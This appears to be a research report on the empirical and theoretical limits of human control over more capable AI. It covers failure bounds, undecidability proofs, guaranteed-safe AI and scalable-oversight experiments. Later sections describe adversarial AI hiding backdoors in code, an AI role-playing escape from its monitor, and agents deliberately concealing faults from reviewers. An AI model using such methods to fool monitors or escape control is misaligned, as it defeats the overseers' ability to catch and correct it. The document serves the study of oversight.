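# How Far People Can Control AI More Capable Than Themselves: The Evidence, and Its Use in Policy

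## What control means and what an empirical bound on it would be

People have control of an AI system to the extent that they can direct it, correct it or stop it, even when it tends to act otherwise. With a weak system, this mostly takes attention. It is much harder when the system outperforms its overseers, because they have to judge whether work they could not have produced is sound, and keep up with a machine that finishes the work in minutes.

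Patients already judge surgeons and company boards judge engineers, usually without being able to do either job, but the arrangements that work for expert employees may not work for AI systems. Google DeepMind assumed something like this level of oversight in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for AI systems inside the company. An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), objected that the company had asserted this standard of human oversight without demonstrating it. AI systems act faster than employees, produce more than anyone can realistically read, and in some narrow skills already exceed what a reviewer can follow. Many copies of a system also share the same weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so a fault in one copy is probably in all of them, whereas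 dishonesty in one employee usually doesn't extend to the others.

### Control, oversight and alignment

Suppose an online shop gives an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by itself) access to its software and asks it to make the checkout page load faster. The agent does so, partly by removing a slow check for stolen payment cards. Oversight means watching and judging what an AI system does, so that people can find and correct errors and misconduct. In this case, an engineer reads the change and notices that the check is gone. Control is the ability to do something about it. The engineer can reject the change, restore the old version, give new instructions or cut off the agent's access, and these steps work whether or not the agent is disposed to get its version through. Alignment is how well the agent's own behaviour and goals match what people intended. An aligned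 agent would have kept the card check, because nobody wanted a faster page if it meant more fraud.

Any one of these can exist without the others. An engineer who learns of the missing check from a log a month later, and has no authority to restore it, has oversight but not control. A company that could undo any change but reads none of them will not use that power in time. And if an aligned agent serves a company well for years, but the company could never have stopped it, the company was lucky and did not have control.

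Definitions of control differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines it as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, and notes that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight more strictly. Control acts before or during operation and is part of running the system, while oversight acts afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance. The paper calls the two together "supervision". In the online shop, an automatic rule that refuses any change to the card check would be control. A quarterly review of the agent's changes would be oversight, and so would an exercise before launch in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

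Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight is not sharp, since they also recognise an "active oversight" in which a person watches in real time and steps in. Their main point still holds: oversight alone prevents nothing, because some form of control has to act on what it finds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead includes intervention in its definition of oversight, which ranges from a radiologist correcting a single AI-generated report to a compliance officer ordering a hospital to retrain its model.

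From here on, "control" and "oversight" mean what they meant in the online shop example. Control is the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, at any time and by any means. Oversight is the watching and judging that control usually depends on. Testing whether an overseer notices a fault is fairly easy, but testing the whole chain that ends in a repair is much harder. Using separate words makes it harder to present a successful test of oversight as proof of control.

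Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple metric that shows how losses at each stage of supervision compound. It multiplies the share of cases that supervision covers, the share of failures it detects in those cases, and the share of detected failures that people correct. Suppose the shop's engineers read 90 per cent of the agent's changes, catch 80 per cent of the faults in them and repair 95 per cent of those in time. The product is about 68 per cent, so nearly a third of the faults still do damage.

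Manheim and Homewood regard real-time oversight of AI-written code changes as not meaningful, because even the developers of a complex system very often do not understand what a change to it will do. Automated tests or formal guarantees can help where a human observer cannot. A person also cannot prevent harm that occurs before they have had time to understand and react. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that an emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if someone has foreseen and specified those events.

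Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree rather than a threshold that a system crosses on a particular day. The definition also implies degrees, because the losses can be larger or smaller. For example, a shop that has let go of every engineer who understood its checkout code can still switch off its AI agent, but it may have to close the checkout to do so.

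### The capability gap

The capability gap is how much more able an AI system is than the person or AI that oversees it. It depends on the task, so an agent may be much better than an engineer at finding a flaw in an algorithm but much worse at knowing why the company added a card check. The gap also depends on the help the overseer has. This is the idea behind scalable oversight, a set of methods by which weaker overseers, often with AI assistance, supervise stronger AI systems.

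The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work. Casper and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that can do any cognitive work "far beyond human level". Nobody has built such a system, so every measurement of control comes from a smaller gap in capability or from one that researchers created by handicapping the overseer.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar phrase for something much larger. Its "capability-control gap" is the consequential capability of AI systems at a given time, minus the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. The subtraction is schematic, since neither quantity has an agreed unit. Two of the paper's cautions also apply to the narrower gap between one AI and one overseer. First, a widening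 gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and a gap that has stayed the same for years may always have been unsafe. Second, a system can be hard to control without surpassing people at everything if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions. Any statement about control therefore has to include the size of the gap, but the size alone does not establish whether people have control.

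### What a bound has to state

An empirical bound is a limit on how well control works, estimated from measurements and valid only under stated conditions. "Our engineers catch most of the agent's mistakes" is not a bound. To get one, the shop would need to run a test like the following hypothetical one.

A company prepares 200 changes to its payment code, each containing a serious fault, and mixes them with sound changes. Its engineers review every change, with half an hour for each and a smaller AI model to consult, and let 12 of the 200 faulty ones through. On a separate set of programming problems, the AI agent solves 90 per cent, and the engineers solve 60 per cent with the same time and assistant.

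The bound must specify a task (spotting serious faults in changes to payment code), an overseer (these engineers, with their half hour and their assistant), a gap (90 per cent against 60 on the problem set) and a failure rate (12 in 200, or 6 per cent). It must also specify a confidence level, because 200 trials cannot fix the true rate exactly. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 9.6 per cent.

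The figure is useless if any of these is missing. People are most likely to leave out the gap, and without it no one can guess whether the result will hold for the next model, which may solve 97 per cent of the problems. Casper and colleagues ask for a similar list in evaluation reports: the version of the system, its environment, the task, the procedure for drawing out what the system can do, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. The version matters because if the shop replaces its agent in March, a bound from February no longer describes the system in use.

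### Lower and upper bounds on failure

The 12 misses in 200 give us both a lower and an upper bound on how often oversight fails. The lower bound, the claim that it fails at least this often, is about 3.5 per cent. At that failure rate, 12 *or more* misses would turn up only 5 per cent of the time. The upper bound, the claim that it fails no more often than this, is about 9.6 per cent, the rate at which 12 *or fewer* misses would turn up only 5 per cent of the time.

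The lower bound, though, is much stronger evidence than the upper bound. Suppose that outside the test the agent deliberately hides a fault where the engineers are least likely to look. The lower bound on how badly these engineers can do still holds, because the worst the agent could try is at least as bad for them as what they have already faced. The upper bound may not hold, because nobody tested that behaviour.

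On the overseer's side it is the upper bound that carries over. Better engineers with a better assistant might miss fewer faults, so 3.5 per cent is no floor for oversight in general. But 9.6 per cent remains a ceiling on what the best available overseer would miss, provided the faults are of the kind in the test. Write f(o, a) for the failure rate when overseer o meets AI behaviour a. A measurement of f(o, a) then guarantees only this:

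min f(o′, a) ≤ f(o, a) ≤ max f(o, a′)

where the minimum runs over all possible overseers o′ and the maximum over everything a′ that the AI might do.

A regulator would most like to know how often the best available overseer fails against the worst behaviour, but a single measurement gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on that rate. For an upper bound, testers have to fix one overseer and search for the behaviour that defeats it most often, and for a lower bound, they have to find one behaviour that defeats every overseer they can assemble. The upper bound is less reliable because the search can miss the worst behaviour if the testers don't think of it or the AI won't show what it can do. A regulator can refuse a use of AI based on a lower bound on failure, but needs an upper bound to permit it.

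### Measured limits and theoretical assurances

This report examines the claim that safety policy should rest on measured limits of this kind and not on theoretical assurances, which are claims of safety based on proof or argument. Interest in the claim has grown with the sense that the measurements are poor. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where both work, it argues that present instruments cannot show whether AI is slipping out of human control, but that improving them is a realistic way to rein in AI and the companies that own it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI risk at the independent evaluator METR, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control,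 and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants far more concrete evidence to be made public. So even people who want policy to rest on evidence concede that much of the evidence does not exist yet. Sceptics can also cite *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), which says that models "perform for the test".

The matter is urgent in December 2026 because AI systems now do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. If they come to do that research themselves, which is called recursive self-improvement, the gap between them and their overseers could widen with each generation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential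 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's study of the AI company Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), warns that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by his colleague (Kaplan, 2026), says that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and Casper and colleagues observe that people may struggle to verify that oversight. Outsiders are poorly placed to check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR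 had found most informative.

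## What mathematical proof can and cannot promise about control

A mathematical proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases no tester thought of, while a measured bound covers only the behaviour that somebody tested. A proof would therefore be a much stronger assurance, if people could get one. Theorists disagree about whether they can. Some use theorems about the limits of computing to argue that nobody can guarantee control of an advanced AI system. Others want developers to build only systems that come with a proof of safety. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the theorems concern arbitrary programs, while the proposals concern programs that engineers have made easy to check.

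### Why no checker works for every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known pessimistic argument. It starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a program, run on a particular input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. Suppose someone had such a procedure. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will loop. The procedure is wrong about this program, so it does not work for every program.

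Alfonseca and colleagues carry the result over from stopping to harm:

1. Suppose that a checker takes any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether running the program on that input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if that run ever ends, does something harmful. The run of T happens inside an isolated computer and hurts nobody.
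3. HaltHarm does harm if T stops on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its second step and does no harm.
4. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm therefore also settles whether T stops on I.
5. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker cannot exist.

For example, T could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number, so HaltHarm would do harm only if the conjecture is false. The checker would have to settle the conjecture, which dates from 1742, before it could clear this short program.

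Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result to properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never outputs a harmful instruction" is such a property.

Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a program. It covers only properties of a program's input-output behavior, so it does not apply to whether a program is longer than a thousand lines, which anyone can decide by counting. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that some of the properties people care about also fall outside the theorem. For example, two programs might always give the same outputs, but one writes a secret into its memory and then erases it. Someone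 watching the memory could read the secret, so only the other program keeps it safe. Containment in this sense depends on more than inputs and outputs, so Rice's theorem does not show that it is undecidable. Fox still expects it to be undecidable, and accepts the original conclusion if harm is defined only by outputs. The HaltHarm argument does not rely on Rice's theorem.

### From checking to control

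In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the wider claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. The paper distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would do them good.

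Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control uses a single order, "Disobey!", which an AI fails to obey whether or not it does what the order says. Delegated control fails because it puts the AI in charge. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes and trade some control for some safety. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement guarantees people both control and safety.

The "Disobey!" argument proves very little about control as most people understand it. It shows that no agent can carry out every sentence that could be phrased as an order. A passenger who shouts "Disobey!" may still be able to take the wheel or switch off the engine, and in that case has lost no control that matters. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concede that the proof covers only explicit control, and only under "degenerate conditions", and that it would equally show that nobody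 can control another human being, or even themselves.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists several dozen impossibility results and records which ones have a proof. It marks as unproven the claims that people cannot interrupt an advanced AI or cannot fully explain its decisions. Some of the proven results are unrelated to the halting problem. One shows that an agent's behaviour does not reveal its goals, because different combinations of goals and planning methods can produce the same actions. The survey concludes that probabilistic guarantees of safety are attainable but a 100 per cent guarantee is not, partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world.

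How high the probability should be is a separate question. Yampolskiy answers that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". A regulator who took this literally could never approve anything that could conceivably lead to catastrophe. The theorems also give no reason to treat a failure rate of one in a billion like one in ten.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also use undecidability to argue that perfect alignment is impossible. They propose that people instead let AI agents with different goals keep one another in check. When they had agents debate ten ethical topics, some agents argued contrarian positions, and open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. These results offer little evidence that rival agents would stop one another from doing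 harm.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem about harm means that every checker fails on some program, but different checkers may fail on different programs, and people have proved a great deal about particular ones. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss one example, the busy beaver problem. The problem is to find which program of a given size, on a very simple kind of computer, writes the most symbols before it stops. No procedure can solve it for every size. When they wrote, the record holder among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and people had been unable to analyze about 40 programs of that size. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, produced a computer-checked proof that the record holder was the winner. Settling the five-state case took decades, even though its programs are far simpler than anything on a phone.

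A checker can also avoid the theorem by leaving some programs undecided. Suppose it can return "safe", "harmful" or "cannot tell", and the operator runs only the programs it marks "safe". Such a checker can be right every time it returns "safe", but it will reject some harmless programs, including some that people can see are harmless. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, find a similar trade-off for AI systems in general. Under their strict definitions, a system that never makes a false claim, and that people assume never makes one, cannot always match human ability.

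Engineers can also design the program so that the checker succeeds. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems only from parts and operations that provably preserve the desired property, and requiring every system to stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network already meets the second requirement, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. Checking its output for every possible input is therefore possible in principle but not in practice, since an input of only 300 bits has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms. It takes less computation to attach a judge, a second program that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system then never emits anything the judge rejects.

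Agents complicate this because they run a model in a loop, feeding the results of each action back in, and the loop may never end even though each pass through the model does. Melo and colleagues propose capping the number of steps, which makes the whole run checkable in principle, but a judge that approves each output separately may still miss harm that several acceptable outputs do together. The journal version's title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), oversells the result. As Melo and colleagues say, a guarantee of halting does not make a system aligned. It does make alignment a question with a computable answer, but someone still has to write the judge.

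Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem is solvable for all of them. Melo and colleagues explain that this doesn't help, because a machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, and checking them all would require a far larger machine, which nobody would have checked.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated and rejected the proposal to restrict what programs can do. Formal verification, which proves that a program meets a written requirement, had worked for tasks such as train scheduling. But they argued that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change would have to be able to run any program and take in the state of the whole world, and any such restriction would prevent this. This is a serious objection to verifying the AI itself, but a weaker one to verifying each action the AI proposes before it is carried out.

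### Guaranteed safe AI

That is one of the main ideas behind a family of proposals that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which launched its Safeguarded AI programme on the same plan.

The approach has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The proof need not refer to how the AI works, so the AI can remain a black box.

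How hard it is to write the specification and the world model depends almost entirely on the task. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples ranging from an AI that translates a program between computer languages to one that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. For the translation, the specification is that the new program does what the old one did, and the world model need only describe the permitted inputs and an attacker's powers. For the interventions, the world model would have to describe the climate, and the specification would have to define a healthy ecosystem.

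Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call proof the only path to controllable advanced AI. They argue that even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They want software to carry its own proof and chips to run only software that has one. They expect most deployed software to be conventional code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI systems would discover useful methods and then write them out as code with a proof attached.

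People can use a program to check a proof without understanding the proof or trusting its author. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, the checking program can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. An old objection is that somebody must also verify the checker, and then whatever verified that, without end. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) concludes from this regress that more computation can only raise the probability that a proof is free of errors. That is true, but the regress soon reaches code that people can inspect themselves.

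### A valid proof that does not prevent harm

Suppose an AI system sets the hourly dose of painkiller that a pump gives a hospital patient. The specification is that the patient's body never contains more than 10 milligrams of the drug. According to the world model, the body removes at least 20 per cent of the drug each hour, and the pump then adds whatever the AI orders. The verifier blocks any order above 2 milligrams.

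Write x for the amount in the body at the start of an hour. At the end of that hour the amount is at most

0.8x + 2

If x is no more than 10, this is no more than 8 + 2 = 10. The patient starts with none of the drug, so the amount never exceeds 10 milligrams. The proof would hold even if the AI were trying to poison the patient.

If the pump is connected to a patient whose failing kidneys remove only 5 per cent of the drug an hour, and the AI orders the full 2 milligrams each time, the amount in the body passes 10 milligrams in the sixth hour and reaches 28 by the end of the day. The proof contains no error, but its world model left out patients who clear the drug this slowly.

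A different patient has healthy kidneys but took a sleeping pill before the operation, and the combination stops the patient's breathing at 6 milligrams of painkiller. This time the world model is right about the painkiller and the system meets its specification throughout, but the people who wrote the specification considered only that drug.

The hospital could make the world model cautious enough to cover every patient, but that could make the system useless to most of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such caution where a model is uncertain. If the model assumes that the body removes as little as 5 per cent of the drug an hour, the largest dose for which the proof works is half a milligram. In a patient with healthy kidneys, the amount in the body would then level off at 2.5 milligrams, a quarter of the permitted maximum, which may be too little to relieve the pain.

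Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a backup system when they appear. In the patient with failing kidneys, a blood test after four hours would show about 7.4 milligrams, above the model's maximum of 5.9, and the hospital would have two hours to spare. The test would not help the patient who took the sleeping pill, because the reading would look normal.

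Doubt about the model can go into the guarantee itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then a proof covering n steps gives a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

that the system meets its specification in reality. With a one in a thousand chance of error each hour, the guarantee for a day is about 98 per cent. For a 30-day stay it is about 49 per cent. And the only way to find ε is to collect data on patients. At that point the proof depends on an empirical bound, which holds only for patients like the ones in the data.

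### The critics and the replies

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think the pump's problem becomes overwhelming once an AI acts in the world at large. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* mainly objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that one proposal for guaranteed safe AI would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker approves of verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself, partly because developers who gave up generally capable AI for verified tools would lose to competitors who did not.

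Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be complete. It can include its own uncertainty and allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting which will occur. This is right, but the painkiller example shows the drawback. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly, so a regulator can challenge them. This seems to be the strongest reply. A hospital could read the pump's model and ask about kidneys, which it could not do with a neural network that had merely performed well in trials.

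They also reply, less convincingly, that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity. A safety proof needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might choose, whereas a dangerous AI needs accurate predictions only about the plan it does choose. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable.

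Researchers are trying to learn world models from data in a form that people can verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a research programme for this and cites early work in which researchers can measure the gap between a model and its simplified, checkable version. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that even an accurate model's predictions are not enough to infer safety. Mistakes can enter when the system observes the world, remembers it, evaluates a plan or carries it out, and they can persist when it updates itself.

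Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips, which the proofs assumed would behave correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware as well, down to the physics, and Dalrymple and colleagues would add sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. Each extension protects against a known kind of attack but requires modeling more of the physical world. What Tegmark and Omohundro call "provably impossible" is impossible only according to that model.

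### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work of producing verified software into four steps: discovering a method, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hard ones. People had built and verified a small operating system, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro called "gargantuan effort". They expected AI to take over this work.

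AI was already getting better at proving theorems when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. They cite an OpenAI system that proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in MetaMath, a library of computer-checked mathematics, in 2020, and a Meta system that proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote computer-checked solutions to three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. As AI takes over more of this work, the labour of writing proofs becomes a much weaker objection to formal verification.

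In pure mathematics, the specification is often short and clear. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means. A reader who trusts the checker needs to understand only that line, however long the proof is. Some requirements in computer security are nearly as clear, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody should be able to get into a computer without valid credentials. Developers could now plausibly produce proofs for much of the software that surrounds an AI system, such as the code that limits its permissions, records its actions or shuts it down.

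Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep responsibility for the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete. Nobody knows how to write a specification for an assistant that must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. AI can propose definitions and find cases where they conflict, but someone still has to decide which one is right.

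## Experiments that match weaker overseers against stronger AI systems

When nobody can write down in advance what a harmless answer looks like, someone has to read the answer and judge it. Most methods of scalable oversight give a weaker overseer an easier task than checking a whole answer alone. In iterated amplification, an overseer builds the answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. For example, an engineer who cannot tell whether an online shop's new checkout code is safe could have one AI attack it and another defend it, then check only the points they disagree on. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also describes consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline. In experiments,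 judges were less accurate with a consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters.

A method that works when the AI is slightly ahead of its overseer may fail when the AI is far ahead. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found no overall advantage for either of two simple protocols they tried on people, and they call for tests of whether performance holds up as models become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this. They wanted failure rates like those regulators already use for other dangerous technologies. The United States, for example, requires nuclear reactors to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

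### Rating overseers and adversaries

The experiments treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to defeat it. Both are language models, and one of them wins. To compare players, Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. If the adversary's rating exceeds the overseer's by d points, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

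An overseer with the same rating as the AI system wins 50 per cent of the time. This falls to 24 per cent for an overseer 200 points behind, about 9 per cent at 400 points behind, and about 1 per cent at 800. The number 400 is a convention from chess.

The team tested about 15 language models, playing each as overseer against every model as adversary. For each game, it gave every model one rating as overseer and another as adversary, because a model that is good at catching deception may not be good at deceiving. It chose the ratings that best reproduced the observed win rates.

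The measure of general ability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The general gap is the difference between two models' Arena ratings, and the game gap is the difference between their ratings at a particular game, both in Elo points. A general gap of 400 can go with a game gap of 50 or 600, depending on how much general ability helps in that game.

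### How general ability turns into skill

Engels and colleagues propose that skill at any game goes through three stages as general ability rises. A model below some minimum cannot really play, so its rating stays flat at the bottom. Above the minimum, its rating rises, roughly in a straight line. Eventually it plays about as well as anyone can, and the rating levels off. If g is general ability, the rating is

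- s₁ when g is below g₁,
- s₁ + m(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂,
- s₂ when g is above g₂.

The slope m says how many points at the game a model gains for each point of general ability.

They first checked this on a children's counting game. Two players count upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the ratings showed all three stages. The weakest models often broke the rules. The strongest found the winning method, which gave the player who went first an advantage that no extra ability in the opponent could remove.

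The same could happen in oversight, in favour of either side. If there is a limit to how well anyone can spot a hidden fault, and overseers reach it before adversaries reach theirs, then making the overseer more able stops helping. For the four oversight games, the paper used a statistical test that penalises needless complexity to determine whether to fit a flat stretch at either end. Its later forecasts assume that neither overseers nor adversaries level off.

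### The four games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers, acting as the overseers, try to identify the one player who is secretly against them. That player removes a villager every night, and the group votes someone out every day. Both sides got better as their general ability rose, but the villagers improved faster.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge that cannot see the source material picks a winner. Stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did hardly any better than weak ones. This pattern is the most encouraging for oversight of the four.

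The results for Backdoor Code were the opposite. In this game, the adversary adds a hidden fault to a working program, and the overseer has to say whether there is one. The task is hard for the adversary, and all the adversaries had lower ratings than the overseers. But the adversaries' ratings rose steeply with model capability, while the overseers' ratings barely changed. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a blog post by the same team, warns that a future model could be better at hiding faults than at finding them.

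In the Wargames simulation, one model plays a fictional company's AI, which is instructed to escape, and another plays its monitor. Each submits five actions per simulated month, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the consequences and picks the winner. Monitors improved faster with general ability than escapers did, though the data for escapers were much noisier. The researchers tried stricter rules to make general ability matter more for escapers, but these had little effect. The results also depend on Gemini's judgment of what is plausible in a story, which may have little to do with what would work in practice.

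Other research gives reasons to doubt that one straight line describes a whole population of models. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) used a smaller version of Mafia and found no uniform advantage for larger models. Grok 3 Mini, a cheap lightweight model, voted correctly 85.7 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model when the study appeared, did so 50.6 per cent of the time, which is about what random voting would give. *SocialGym* (2026) gives more support to the idea of a general scale, at least for games like Mafia, because its six hidden-role games alone reproduced the models' overall ranking. But in its simplest games, which consist only of a table of payoffs, a small version of the Gemma model came second and a version three times its size came last. A company that chose its overseer by general rating alone might do reasonably well on average and still pick a model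 that performs as poorly as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Mafia.

*WOLF* (2025) reports that in several earlier studies of deception games, models lied convincingly but were poor at detecting lies. This does not contradict the Mafia result, because a slope measures how fast players improve, and villagers can improve faster than their opponent and still usually lose.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) qualifies the Debate result. It studied debates about code and logic problems in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. The debate helped a weak judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In two pairings where critic and judge were about equally good, the debate didn't help, and the judge did much less checking once it had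 seen a critique. A single independent critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. So an AI more capable than the overseer can help with oversight if it argues for the right side, a possibility that a model with one overseer and one adversary leaves out.

### What a steeper slope means

In an invented game, an overseer and an adversary are evenly matched when both have a general rating of 1200. For every 100 points of general ability above that, an overseer gains 60 points at the game and an adversary gains 40. If both reach 1400, the overseer is 120 points up and the adversary 80, so the overseer wins about 56 per cent of the time. An overseer at 1400 would win half the time against an adversary at 1500, and an overseer at 1800 would do the same against one at 2100. Because the overseer's skill at the game rises faster with general ability,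 the gap in general ability it can tolerate grows as both sides improve.

That is only true if the overseer improves. An overseer that stays at 1200 wins 39 per cent of its games against an adversary at 1400 and 28 per cent against one at 1600. Because it stays at the same point on its line, its own slope doesn't matter, and how fast its win rate falls depends only on how much each new generation of adversaries gains. Human overseers are in roughly this position, since people do not become much more able with each new model. The favourable slopes in Mafia and Wargames therefore help them only if AI does some of the overseeing.

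In Backdoor Code, adversaries start out behind overseers but improve steeply as models become more capable, while overseers barely improve. Adversaries will therefore eventually overtake overseers, unless their performance levels off first. Tests on models from before that point would show overseers comfortably ahead.

Engels and colleagues advise designers to look for tasks in which overseers start with an advantage and improve a lot as their general ability rises, while adversaries improve little. This advice is sensible when designers can choose the task. A company that wants an AI to write code cannot switch to a task that favors overseers more, such as debating common misconceptions, but it may be able to make code review more like a debate.

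### Nested oversight

Overseeing a much more capable system is hard, so one approach is to work up to it in stages. A trusted weak system oversees a slightly stronger one. If this works, the stronger system becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the system people want to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and they give formulas for the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

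Let A be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and let D be their game gap. Divide A into n equal steps, so each adversary's general rating is A/n points above its overseer's. Assume both slopes are 1, so one point of general ability adds one point at the game in either role.

An adversary with the same general ability as the first overseer is A points less able than the final system, so its game rating is also A points lower. Relative to the first overseer, that puts it at D − A. The adversary in each step is A/n points further up the line, so the game gap in that step is

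d = D − A + A/n

The two lines rise together, so d is the same at every step. All n steps have to succeed. If they are independent, the chance of that is

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))]ⁿ

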